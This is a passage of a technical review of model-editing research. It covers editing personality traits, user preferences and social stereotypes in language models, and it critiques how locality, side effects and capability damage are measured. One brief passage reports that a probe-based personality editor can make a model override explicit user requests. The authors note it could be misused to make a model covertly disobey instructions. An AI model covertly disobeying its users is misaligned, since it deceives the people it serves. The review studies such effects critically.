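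On Llama-2-7b-chat, even the trait metrics disagreed. TPEI was positive at all four tests, which suggests movement toward the target trait, but PAE was negative at all four, which means GPT-4 found less of that trait after the edit than before. Accuracy fell from 34% to 26.5%. MEND was damaging this model's ability to write, so the disagreement may come partly from asking a classifier and GPT-4 to find personality in incoherent text, where such scores mean little.

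The researchers conclude that ES and DD "may not be entirely reliable" for editing opinions. They still think measures based on token probabilities could be useful, but found that these did not correlate well with edit quality. They therefore added accuracy, TPEI and PAE, all of which apply to the edited topic. They added no comparable measures for the outer topics, although Mao's argument for judging the text a model writes applies there too.

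### What the results for prompting show

The two editors that work through the prompt produced fluent replies that usually showed the requested trait. They also had much higher drawdown, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they made the model neurotic or extraverted about other topics. A long instruction before each question can affect the wording, length and tone of a reply, and KL divergence reflects all of these changes.

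The prompt includes a locality requirement by instructing the model to show the target trait when giving an opinion on the edited topic, "while maintaining the expression on other topics". IKE adds demonstrations, and the paper prints three: an extraverted opinion of Arras, an agreeable opinion of Coldplay and a neurotic opinion of bread. All three questions are about the edited topic, so none of these demonstrations shows the model how to withhold the trait on other topics.

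The original IKE, which edits facts, also used demonstrations of unrelated facts that the model should retain. PersonalityEdit adapted it into a simpler form for personality. An equivalent demonstration for personality would make Coldplay the edited topic, ask about Ottawa and give the original model's answer. It would be worth testing whether a few such demonstrations reduce drawdown.

Even without them, IKE had higher accuracy and lower drawdown than the plain prompt. Both editors produced the trait often enough for their effects on other topics to matter, so the two scores are useful together here. IKE's drawdown was still about 18 times MEND's.

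Mao adds that edits became less successful at reaching the target personality as the model grew from 7 to 13 and then 70 billion parameters. He suggests that larger models may be more consistent in their original personality. If so, a large model could have low drawdown partly because the edit has little effect anywhere, including on the topic where the user wanted a change.

### Changes within the edited topic

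The inner and outer topics divide the test by subject, but the researchers wanted to change only one trait within the inner topic. The benchmark has no separate test for the other traits. An edit toward neuroticism about Coldplay might also make the model hostile to the band's fans, a change in agreeableness. If the reply still sounded mainly neurotic, the classifier would label it neurotic, and it would count as a success in the accuracy score.

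This follows from a deliberate choice to simplify PersonalityEdit by considering only one trait in each text, which Mao says makes edits easier to evaluate. Earlier datasets for recognising personality usually labelled each passage for all five traits. The researchers acknowledge two resulting limitations: the classifier can distinguish only three types, and they lack a robust way to examine the different dimensions of personality in a generated reply.

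Accuracy also counts different failures as the same error. If an edit should make the model extraverted about Arras but the reply reads as neurotic, the edit may have had no effect on a reply that was already neurotic, or it may have introduced neuroticism that nobody requested. The researchers report that most failed IKE edits displayed extraversion or neuroticism, which were also the traits that unedited models displayed most. Many of these edits may have had no effect, but the total doesn't separate them from edits that introduced unwanted attitudes.

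A similar problem arises within a single trait, because the metrics check for neuroticism as a whole, although its facets, such as anxiety, anger and depression, come across quite differently in conversation. In one example, the researchers used IKE to edit GPT-J to be neurotic about Justin Bieber. The new reply described his music as a bit down and added that many people were more successful than him. The researchers interpret these remarks as signs of depression and anger and present the edit as a success, though it might not be one for a user who wanted anxiety.

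Like ConvSent, PersonalityEdit doesn't test questions about the edited topic that don't ask for an opinion. A model edited to be neurotic about Coldplay could name the wrong city when asked where the band formed, or add three sentences of worry to the right answer, without affecting any of the five scores.

The human evaluation found that edited replies about unrelated topics often shared phrases, especially after edits toward neuroticism. "I'm just not a fan" appeared in several opinions of performers, and replies called both Matisse's art and the Loire "just so... basic". Each topic was the target of its own edit, so this isn't spillover, but it suggests that the editor had learned a general way of sounding neurotic and reused it across topics. Searching for the same phrases in replies about outer topics would be a simple first check on whether that manner had spread beyond the edited topic.

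## What was left to stay the same once a trait was edited for every topic?

After PersonalityEdit, researchers began to edit personality traits without tying them to a topic. Suppose the instruction "be anxious about Coldplay" becomes "be anxious". The model should now sound anxious about Radiohead, Ottawa and large crowds too, so questions about them can no longer serve as out-of-scope inputs. ConvSent and PersonalityEdit took all their controls from other topics, and a trait-wide edit leaves no other topics to use.

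After the edit, the model should still name the right city when asked where Coldplay formed, and it should be no worse at arithmetic. It also shouldn't become hostile or careless, because the edit wasn't meant to change agreeableness or conscientiousness. It is less clear how the model should respond when a user explicitly asks for a calm reply.

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 edited a trait for every topic and tested the model's abilities, but none reported whether other traits changed. They used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their figures are a poor guide to the largest current models.

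### How the edits work

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, used PersonalityEdit's topics but dropped its boundary between them. Their editor leaves the weights alone and changes the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. It works as follows:

1. The researchers told a model to answer as an assistant with one of PersonalityEdit's three traits, asked its opinion of a topic, and recorded the hidden state at every layer.
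2. For each layer they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the requested trait from the hidden state.
3. While the model writes a new reply, the editor applies each layer's probe at every token. If the probe already predicts the target trait, the editor does nothing.
4. Otherwise, it moves the hidden state just far enough for the probe to give the target trait a chosen probability.

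The size and direction of the move are:

Δ = [σ⁻¹(p̂) − b − w·h] · w / ‖w‖²

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are the probe's weights and offset for the target trait, and p̂ is the chosen probability, which σ⁻¹ converts into a probe score. The bracket is the gap between the required probe score and the current one. Nothing in the formula depends on the topic, so the edit applies to every reply while it is switched on.

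In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) edited the model's weights instead. Their method, PALETTE, treats a model's statements about itself as if they were facts. The statements come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that places people on four pairs of opposites, such as thinking and feeling. One item is about whether emotional appeals or factual arguments are more persuasive. If the model completes "I usually feel more persuaded by" with an answer about emotion, PALETTE edits the model so that the next word is "factual". Each personality change takes twelve such edits.

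PALETTE makes each edit with r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, which adds this update to one layer's weights W₀:

Δ = (v − W₀k) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The vector k represents the sentence's subject inside the model, v is the output that produces the new word, and C measures how such vectors usually vary. After the update, the layer turns k into exactly v. Its output for another input vector k′ changes in proportion to kᵀC⁻¹k′, which is large when k′ resembles k.

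In a factual edit, the subject is a name such as "France", which limits the sentences the edit is likely to affect. PALETTE's subject is usually "I" or "me", which can appear in a reply about anything. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts kept the relation and changed the subject, so the equivalent for PALETTE might be a prompt such as "My sister usually feels more persuaded by", but Hwang and colleagues report no such test.

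Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, started from a doubt about an earlier method called NPTI, which alters the activity of about 20,000 neurons for each trait. They asked whether all those neurons had anything to do with personality. Their own editor changes far fewer:

1. For each trait, they collected 1,000 pairs of samples, one expressing the trait strongly and the other weakly, and recorded the activity of the neurons in each layer.
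2. They calculated each neuron's average difference between the two groups.
3. They kept a neuron only if this difference was large compared with the neuron's usual variation (a Cohen's d above 0.8 in either direction) and among the largest 0.5%.
4. While the model writes, the editor adds a multiple of the difference to those neurons to strengthen the trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait.

This leaves between 1,000 and 1,500 neurons per trait. About half respond more to the strong samples and half to the weak ones. NPTI changes an average of 21,223 neurons to strengthen a trait.

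### Did the trait change, even against the user's request?

All three editors changed the target trait, but by very different amounts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how strongly replies from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 10. DPN-LE averaged 9.11, close to NPTI's 9.43. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPN-LE raised the average from 5.99 to 8.89.

Hwang and colleagues asked models to respond to messages from a collection of emotional conversations, and had GPT-4o score the responses by dividing 100% between the two sides of the relevant MBTI pair. PALETTE raised the share for thinking from 36.5% to 62.0% on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, but only from 38.1% to 44.4% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. It can also edit Big Five traits, and raised neuroticism on the Qwen model from 23.0% to 39.0%.

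Ju and colleagues set a harder task, in which the prompt asked for one trait and the edit for another. They counted a reply as a success if a classifier trained on PersonalityEdit's data labeled it with the edit's trait. On LLaMA 3.1 8B Base, their method turned requested agreeableness into neuroticism in 48.57% of cases, while IKE and MEND never did. It turned requested neuroticism into agreeableness in only 3.13% of cases, while IKE did so in 13.33%. Across all six combinations, their method averaged 44.33%, compared with 32.66% for IKE and 30.28% for MEND.

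These tests treat a request that contradicts the edited trait as in scope, so an edit succeeds if it overrides the request. One could equally treat the request as out of scope, arguing that a user who asks for an agreeable reply should get one. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their method to make a model covertly disobey explicit instructions.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), an attempt to shift extraversion had no observable effect once the prompt described an extraverted character. By Ju and colleagues' standard, the edit failed, but someone who wants a model to follow its prompt would call this good locality.

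Hwang and colleagues also tested contrary prompts, but their score, R = 1 / |p − 0.5|, is difficult to interpret. Here p is the share of the personality that the prompt requests. If the edited model adopts that personality almost completely, with p at 0.9, R is 2.5. If it keeps its edited personality almost completely, with p at 0.1, R is also 2.5. The score rises as the model gets closer to halfway between the two personalities, which isn't what a user who requested either one would want. A separate comparison under contrary prompts gives more direct evidence of resistance, because the edited model expressed the prompt's personality better than the original model did in at most half of the cases.

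### Nobody reported the other traits

As in PersonalityEdit, Ju and colleagues' classifier gives each reply one label, and GPT-4 rates only the target trait, so both can miss what remains of the original trait. In one example, the prompt asks for a neurotic opinion of Murano, the Venetian island, while the edit is meant to produce an agreeable one. The edited reply praises the island as lovely and peaceful, but it also includes stammering, fidgeting and a nervous smile. If the classifier labels it agreeable, the edit counts as a complete success, even though much of the neuroticism remains.

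In PALETTE, the shares for a target trait and its opposite, such as thinking and feeling, add up to 100%, so scoring one also scores the other, but not the other three pairs of traits. Hwang and colleagues edited introversion and thinking together, raising introversion from 56.0% to 66.5% and thinking from 36.5% to 65.2%. For the single edits, they give only the score on the edited pair, so a reader can't tell whether the thinking edit alone made the model more introverted.

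Zheng and colleagues tested one trait at a time, and list combinations of traits as unexplored. They also gave the model a 300-item personality questionnaire, but the scores measure how closely the model can match real people on each trait, not how raising neuroticism affects agreeableness.

The lack of such a check matters especially for DPN-LE, because Zheng and colleagues describe the neurons they select as specific to personality. Their selection compares strong and weak expressions of the same trait, so a neuron that responds strongly to anxious text could respond just as strongly to hostile text, or to a maths problem, and still pass. The first criterion also isn't very selective. In layer 12 of the LLaMA model, between 21% and 41% of neurons passed it, depending on the trait, so most of the reduction comes from keeping only the largest differences. The experiment shows that changing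 1,000 to 1,500 neurons can produce nearly the same trait score as changing 20,000, but not that those neurons affect only personality.

Measuring the other traits would have been fairly easy, since the researchers already used models as judges. Two studies of steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, did so. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) measured each of its five edits on all five target behaviours, and *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) examined how changing each Big Five trait affected the others. Both found that steering also affected behaviours or traits it did not target.

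### Tests of ability and fluency

Ju and colleagues used the MMLU exam to look for side effects. LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.75% before editing and between 63.15% and 63.54% after editing with their method, depending on the trait. IKE reduced the score to about 60% and MEND to about 59%. On LLaMA 2 7B Chat, their editor made practically no difference. They give no separate score for fluency.

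Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the naturalness and coherence of replies from 1 to 5. On the Qwen model, seven of the eight edits left naturalness within 0.1 of its original 4.08. The eighth, an edit toward "perceiving" (the MBTI's term for a flexible and spontaneous style), lowered naturalness to 3.64.

Hwang and colleagues also used HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The original model scored 0.14 and the edited versions scored between 0.10 and 0.14. They call these differences negligible, but 0.10 is more than a quarter below 0.14, and the original model solved so few problems that its score had little room to fall. Their quality tables for Mistral and Qwen are identical in every cell, probably because of a copying error, so the Mistral table can't confirm the result on a second model.

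Zheng and colleagues found much more serious damage. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct originally solved 75.36% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When NPTI lowered the model's openness, the score fell by 66.03 percentage points, to about 9%. The next table shows average changes over the five traits, in percentage points. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Editor | GSM8K, trait raised | GSM8K, trait lowered | TriviaQA, trait raised | TriviaQA, trait lowered |
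|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | −16.00 | −40.79 | −5.12 | −6.46 |
| DPN-LE | −10.31 | −5.14 | −6.24 | −8.18 |
| DPN-LE, weighted | −7.08 | −5.93 | −3.98 | −5.86 |

The weighted version makes slightly smaller changes to neurons that distinguish the trait less clearly. Both versions preserve mathematical ability much better than NPTI does, but the unweighted one does more harm to factual recall. Lowering extraversion with the weighted version still reduced the GSM8K score by 17.89 points, and raising neuroticism reduced it by 11.37.

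These figures may also slightly overstate how well DPN-LE preserves ability. Zheng and colleagues measured ability with the editing strength set to 0.8. In a separate experiment, the unweighted editor's trait score at that strength was 8.02, so the score of 9.11 in the main results seems to come from stronger edits, which might reduce ability more. Fluency was 9.85 at a strength of 0.8 and 9.08 in the main results.

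However, a changed score isn't always damage. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) tested edited models on social tasks and found that more agreeableness helped with managing anger but slightly hurt performance on tasks that require acting on one's own behalf. More openness made the model worse at managing responsibilities. These changes resemble what psychologists find in people, so they could be part of the requested trait. That would be harder to argue for an extraversion edit that lowers the model's mathematics score by 18 points.

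### Preference editing had a stricter definition and the same kind of test

Some researchers use model editing to store a particular user's preferences. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines the out-of-scope set explicitly and very strictly. For every input x outside the edit's set, the edited model f* must give the same output as the original model f, so f*(x) = f(x).

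An edit might record that a user's hobby is cycling. The in-scope questions include "What's my hobby?" and less direct ones, such as a request for a good way to stay active and get around town. To help the model recognise indirect questions, Huang, Cui and colleagues edit a cluster of related terms, such as "pastime" and "recreation", as well as the original. This deliberately widens the edit, so it becomes more important to check whether the model still answers normally when the user asks about a favourite food, or how a sister might get around town.

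Their locality tests contain no such questions. They compare accuracy before and after editing on BoolQ and NaturalQuestions, which test general knowledge, GSM8K, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With ROME on Llama3-8B, no average changed by more than half a percentage point. On OLMo2-7B, the largest drop was 1.34 points. These tests cover only inputs far from the edit, although the definition includes every input outside it.

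### What a retained capability score can show

Capability tests are good at finding general damage. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, NPTI had an average fluency score of 9.86 out of 10 and the highest average trait score. Someone who read only the edited model's replies about personality would have had no reason to suspect that NPTI had ruined its mathematics. If an edited model keeps its scores on several varied tests, it probably hasn't suffered this kind of damage.

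A model's score can stay the same even when its answers change. If an edit makes a model miss 50 exam questions it used to get right, and get right 50 it used to miss, its accuracy stays the same. Drawdown, as Mitchell and colleagues defined it, would count all 100 as changes.

The larger problem is that exam questions seldom elicit an attitude. A model edited to be anxious about every topic could still solve an equation or answer a chemistry question correctly. The edit could also have unintentionally made the model hostile without lowering its score.

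*PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of this gap. It edits LLaMA 3.1 8B to answer survey questions on social and political topics the way a particular person did. For example, one edit makes the model answer "worry a little" to a question about becoming a victim of terrorism. The locality score averages results on MMLU and GLUE, a collection of language tests. It was 62.85 before editing and 62.88 after editing with AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT designed to interfere less with other knowledge.

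In the study's main test, 200 edits per person raised the model's accuracy on that person's answers to questions that weren't edited from 33.38% to 44.67%. Most people had more than 700 such questions. Accuracy can't rise by 11 percentage points unless at least 11% of the model's answers change, so the edits must have altered many opinions that the locality score doesn't cover.

Some of those changes carried over to other topics. In another experiment, Huang, Chen and Yen made 120 edits from a single topic for each of ten people, then tested the model on the rest of that topic and on all the others. Accuracy on the other topics rose by an average of 3.54 points, improving for nine people and falling for one. Within the edited topic, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.76 points to a gain of 22.58.

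Huang, Chen and Yen treat these effects as transfer, which is reasonable when the aim is to predict a person's other opinions. ConvSent's rule would count every changed answer on another topic as drawdown. We can't tell which view is right from a capability average, because the average is the same under both.

The final table compares the five editing studies. The three that edit traits don't define an out-of-scope set, so their entries list the unrelated tasks the researchers used to check for damage.

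| Study | Scope of the edit | Out-of-scope inputs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | One of three traits, in every reply | MMLU questions | Accuracy |
| Hwang and colleagues | One side of an MBTI pair or one Big Five trait, in every reply | HumanEval programming problems | HumanEval score |
| Zheng and colleagues | One Big Five trait, raised or lowered in every reply | GSM8K, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts | Accuracy on GSM8K; match with the correct answer on the others |
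| Huang, Cui and colleagues | Direct and indirect questions about a user's preference | By definition, every other input; in the tests, general knowledge, mathematics and sentence reasoning | Accuracy |
| Huang, Chen and Yen | One person's survey opinions | MMLU and GLUE questions | Average score |

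## What side effects did studies that edit out social bias look for?

Studies that edit out social bias have mostly looked for two side effects. Some tested whether the edited model still gave the same answers about unrelated facts, and others whether it still preferred a meaningful sentence to nonsense. Several also used general exams, as the trait studies did.

### How a stereotype becomes an edit

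A factual edit replaces one answer with another, but a stereotype has no correct answer to put in its place. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, one that expresses the stereotype and one that goes against it. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) is a widely used set of such sentences, collected from crowdworkers in the United States and covering gender, profession, race and religion. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with three options for the blank: "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (an unrelated word that makes the sentence meaningless).

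The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype. A neutral model scores 50. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the nonsense one, so the ideal is 100. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two:

icat = lms · min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

The combined score equals the language modelling score when the stereotype score is 50, and is zero when the stereotype score is 0 or 100. A model that always prefers the anti-stereotype therefore counts as fully biased.

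A neutral score of 50 does not by itself show that a model is unbiased. A model also scores 50 if it chooses at random, or if it strongly prefers the stereotype on half of the items and disfavors it equally strongly on the other half.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second common test. Each pair of sentences makes the same claim about two different groups, whereas StereoSet varies the claim about a single group. For example, one pair describes a discovery that nobody would expect from an astrophysicist, who is female in one sentence and male in the other. The test has 1,508 pairs covering nine types of bias. The neutral score is again 50, but there is no nonsense option. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that the pairs are short and isolated, which limits what they can show about bias in longer contexts.

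Some group names are more common than others, and Nangia and colleagues designed their scoring to correct for this. The scoring works for models that fill gaps in a sentence, but they knew of no reliable equivalent for models that write from left to right, which include every model in the editing studies below. A score of exactly 50 is therefore a less precise target for these models than it seems.

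### Unrelated facts as the test of locality

An earlier benchmark, DUnE, included bias edits, but their format suited only editors that don't change the model's weights. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, turned StereoSet's sentence pairs into edits that ROME and similar editors can also make. They split each sentence after its subject. In their example, the prompt is "The guitarist" and the new continuation is "looked so nerdy playing for the audience", whereas the guitarist looked cool in the stereotyped version.

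For each model, the edits covered only pairs in which the model gave the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, which left 929 edits for LLaMA-2-7B. An edit succeeds if it makes the less stereotyped sentence the more probable one. An editor that succeeded on all 929 pairs would move the stereotype score on those pairs from 100 to 0, which Nadeem and colleagues would count as complete bias in the opposite direction, not as neutrality.

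Yan and colleagues measured locality by sampling prompts from CounterFact and checking whether the model's predictions changed. They call the percentage of predictions that stayed the same "knowledge accuracy". For the guitarist edit, the prompt is "DiskCopy, a product manufactured by", which the model should still complete with "Apple". This is an easy out-of-scope input, like the question about Mount Whillans, because DiskCopy is unrelated to guitarists.

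The table gives the results for single edits on LLaMA-2-7B, in percent.

| Editor | Edit success | Knowledge accuracy | Success on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40.04 | 97.25 | 1.72 |
| MEND | 91.71 | 96.73 | 6.24 |
| ROME | 95.80 | 97.38 | 4.95 |
| MEMIT | 94.19 | 98.82 | 3.12 |
| SERAC | 99.25 | 99.62 | 2.80 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 74.32 | 0.00 |

IKE is the exception on knowledge accuracy, since about a quarter of the unrelated predictions changed.

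An editor that changes nothing can get high knowledge accuracy, just as it could get a low drawdown on ConvSent. On GPT2-XL, MEND had the highest knowledge accuracy of any editor, 99.87%, but an edit success of zero.

The last column helps explain why the other editors did so little harm. Yan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three paraphrases of each sentence. An edit passes if every paraphrase of the less stereotyped sentence is more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotyped one. Hardly any edit passed, even for a test that requires all nine comparisons to come out right. The edited sentence itself did much better. With ROME, it was more probable than all the paraphrases of the stereotyped sentence in 94.62% of cases. Most edits seem to have made one particular sentence more probable without much changing how the model describes guitarists, so they were unlikely to affect a fact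 about Apple.

### What happened after hundreds of edits

A developer would want to remove more than one stereotyped sentence, so Yan and colleagues also made the edits one after another. With plain fine-tuning, knowledge accuracy fell from 88.64% after one edit to 60.42% after four, 29.88% after sixteen and 1.36% after all 929. With ROME, MEMIT and MEND, it stayed higher for longer but dropped sharply after more than 32 edits. These three methods' success on the sentences they had already edited also fell, toward 40%. SERAC's success stayed near 100%, with little loss of knowledge accuracy.

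Yan and colleagues tried to limit side effects by editing only the most informative words in each sentence. After all 929 edits, this raised fine-tuning's success rate from 40.44% to 71.13%. Knowledge accuracy, the share of predictions about unrelated facts that stayed the same, rose only from 1.36% to 8.86%.

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and some newer editors handle long sequences of edits far better, at least for facts. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.83 after 200 factual edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Other recent editors still damage the model. In *ManiEdit* (2026), AnyEdit and RECT reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to nearly zero accuracy on three language tests within 100 edits, while the paper's own method kept accuracy near its original level after 500. Neither study edited stereotypes.

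### Two checks that disagree

Yan and colleagues also tested the edited LLaMA-2 models on CrowS-Pairs and on general exams. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing scores about 50%. OpenbookQA consists of science questions with four options. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far the weights can move. The third column, the distance from neutrality, is calculated from the second.

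| Editor | CrowS-Pairs | Distance from 50 | WinoGrande | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.91 | 16.91 | 69.14 | 31.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.92 | 2.08 | 49.51 | 13.13 |
| ROME | 47.47 | 2.53 | 50.07 | 14.53 |
| MEND | 52.69 | 2.69 | 50.72 | 15.20 |
| SERAC | 54.46 | 4.46 | 38.74 | 17.60 |
| MEMIT | 42.12 | 7.88 | 50.75 | 14.87 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 64.78 | 14.78 | 68.56 | 31.33 |

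SERAC kept its knowledge accuracy through hundreds of edits, but its WinoGrande score fell from 69.14 to 38.74, well below chance. Testing only unrelated facts would therefore make the edits look local and miss this drop.

Yan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but SERAC's routing may be the reason. An answer can change only if the scope classifier sends the question to the counterfactual model, so a 30-point fall means the classifier sent at least 30% of the WinoGrande questions there. Many of these questions, like StereoSet's, are short sentences about people, so the classifier may have mistaken them for edited stereotypes. A prompt like "DiskCopy, a product manufactured by" is much easier to tell apart from a sentence about a guitarist.

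Factual editing has had a similar problem. Many editing methods protect a model's other knowledge by limiting changes on a sample of text, often from Wikipedia. In *Moir* (2026), models that received 20,000 edits with this safeguard scored 10.9% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, against 79.9% with the paper's alternative. Wikipedia contains many facts but little step-by-step arithmetic, so the safeguard did not protect the models' ability to solve mathematics problems.

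A neutral model scores 50 on CrowS-Pairs, but Yan and colleagues treat a lower score as better and rank MEMIT first for its 42.12. At that score, the edited model preferred the less stereotyped sentence in about 58% of pairs. By distance from 50, MEMIT comes fifth of the six editors, although it is still closer to neutral than the unedited model. More recent work, such as *Debias It Yourself* (2026), states explicitly that scores should be judged by their closeness to 50.

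Even the CrowS-Pairs scores nearest to 50 may reflect damage to the model rather than less bias. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEND brought the model close to 50 on CrowS-Pairs, but also to about 50 on WinoGrande, where that score means guessing. A model that could no longer tell a likely sentence from an unlikely one would get the same two scores. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) raised this doubt about older methods, most of which made language modelling worse.

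In Yan and colleagues' study, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 38.96 to between 48 and 52 for every editor except constrained fine-tuning. They suggest that removing bias may make a model more truthful. But here too, the edits may have damaged the model, which could then repeat fewer misconceptions because it has become worse at predicting what people often write.

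Overshooting can be much more extreme than MEMIT's 42.12. In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied four editors (ROME, a revised ROME, MEND and MEMIT) to gender bias in Llama3.2-3B. After "The nurse smiled because", the original model gave "she" a probability of 53% and "he" 2%. Editing changed these to 0% and 100%. Their bias measure is the average absolute difference between the two probabilities, so a reversed stereotype also counts as bias. It rose from 0.26 to at least 0.90 with all four editors. The edited models also stopped following explicit hints about gender in the prompt.

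### Keeping nonsense improbable

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, made neutrality the goal of the edit itself. Their editor, BiasEdit, produces weight updates much as MEND does, but they train it with two losses. With "e" for the edited model and "base" for the original, these are:

L_debias = KL(P_e(stereotype) ‖ P_e(anti-stereotype)) + KL(P_e(anti-stereotype) ‖ P_e(stereotype))

L_retain = KL(P_base(nonsense) ‖ P_e(nonsense))

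The total loss is L_debias + λ · L_retain, where λ sets the weight of the retention loss. The debiasing loss is zero when the edited model gives "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" the same probability. The retention loss is zero when "Girls tend to be more fish than boys" has the same probability as before the edit. The retention loss works like drawdown, with nonsense sentences as the only out-of-scope inputs.

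Nadeem and colleagues provided no training set for StereoSet because they wanted it to measure models that had not trained on it. Xu and colleagues trained their editor on StereoSet's test items and tested it on the development items. The two sets fill the blanks with different words, but they use the same kind of item, including nonsense completions.

These are the results for Llama3-8B, in percent:

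| Type of bias | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Language modelling before | Language modelling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.25 | 49.18 | 95.81 | 82.39 |
| Race | 65.01 | 53.51 | 92.47 | 80.70 |
| Religion | 60.87 | 51.13 | 91.33 | 81.31 |

The edit brought stereotype scores much closer to neutral than any of the older methods compared. Xu and colleagues also claim "little to no impact" on language modelling, which is hard to accept for this model because, on the gender items, it preferred a nonsense sentence in about 18% of comparisons after the edit, up from 4%. The general exams suggested less damage. OpenbookQA fell from 80.80% to 78.94%, and COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, from 68.00% to 67.90%. BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, fell more, from 70.00% to 65.18%. The nonsense sentences probably revealed the most damage because they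 are closer to the edit than any exam question.

Xu and colleagues then trained the editor without the retention loss. On GPT2-medium, the stereotype score for gender was 52.55, close enough to neutral to look like a success. But the language modelling score fell by 52.36 points, from 93.39 to about 41, compared with a fall of 8.82 points when they included the retention loss. A score of 41 means that the model rated nonsense as more likely than meaningful text in more than half of cases. The language modelling score fell even further for race (59.96 points) and religion (61.54).

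This happens because the debiasing loss only requires the two sentences to be equally probable, so an editor can satisfy it by making both extremely improbable. The stereotype score doesn't show this damage because it only compares the two sentences with each other. Nadeem and colleagues' combined score does show it. By their formula, GPT2-medium scores about 64 on gender before editing, about 84 after editing with the retention loss, and about 39 after editing without it.

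Xu and colleagues also replaced the words in the blanks with synonyms, to see whether the edit generalised. Here they reported a side effect without discussing it. Mistral-7B had been close to neutral for gender on these sentences, with a stereotype score of 48.20, and the edit moved it to 58.17. (The same figure appears three times in the table, so it may be a slip.)

A nonsense sentence shares the group and nearly all the wording with the edit, which makes it a better control in that respect than a fact about DiskCopy. But it tests whether the model can still distinguish sense from nonsense, not whether the edit changed other opinions it expresses about girls. If the edit also made the model describe girls as dishonest, "Girls tend to be more fish than boys" would be just as improbable as before, and the retention loss could still be zero. The equivalent for the Coldplay edit would be to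 check that the model still assigns a low probability to "Coldplay makes me feel carpet", but a model that expressed anxiety about everything would also pass that check.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that testing only prepared sentences limits their study. They think examining the text the model writes would be more appropriate for chat models.

### The same checks in later studies

Researchers have kept using these checks, sometimes with better protection against overshooting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained models to forget stereotypes and retain anti-stereotypes, using a KL term to keep predictions on unrelated text steady. If the stereotype score for one type of bias drops below 50 during training, their method, BiasUnlearn, reverses the training for that type by swapping the stereotype and anti-stereotype sets.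 On Llama3-8B, the overall stereotype score fell from 67.69 to 51.71.

They also ran BiasEdit on the same model and got a stereotype score of 45.2, below the neutral score of 50. Their table lists BiasEdit's loss in language modelling as 26.07 points for Llama3-8B and 13.56 for Mistral-7B. These two figures are probably swapped, because the combined scores in the same table are correct only if they are exchanged. If so, the loss for Llama3-8B is 13.56 points, close to what Xu and colleagues found in their own tests. BiasUnlearn's loss was under two points on both models, with or without the swap.

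*MASCRDM* (2026) reuses BiasUnlearn on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and aims to stop training once every type of bias scores within two points of 50. It again uses the unrelated text to protect the model's general abilities. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses StereoSet's nonsense options and the combined score. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) uses the nonsense options to audit several methods, including BiasEdit, and also tests types of bias that the edit did not target.

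Other work focuses more on general capability. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) says that debiasing methods often overlook how they affect a model's original abilities, and claims to preserve those abilities by editing only selected neurons. *Debias It Yourself* includes BiasEdit in a comparison on much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B. BiasEdit did well on some bias benchmarks, but not consistently.

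*Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which changes a model by redirecting its internal representations, shows why it helps to report the nonsense choices separately. The paper reports how often a model ranks each of StereoSet's three options first. With one version of the method, the stereotype rate fell from 52.7% to 45.6%, while the anti-stereotype rate rose only from 35.8% to 37.6% and the nonsense rate rose from 11.5% to 16.8%. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model choosing nonsense more often.

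## Which benchmarks tested inputs close to the edit, and what did they find?

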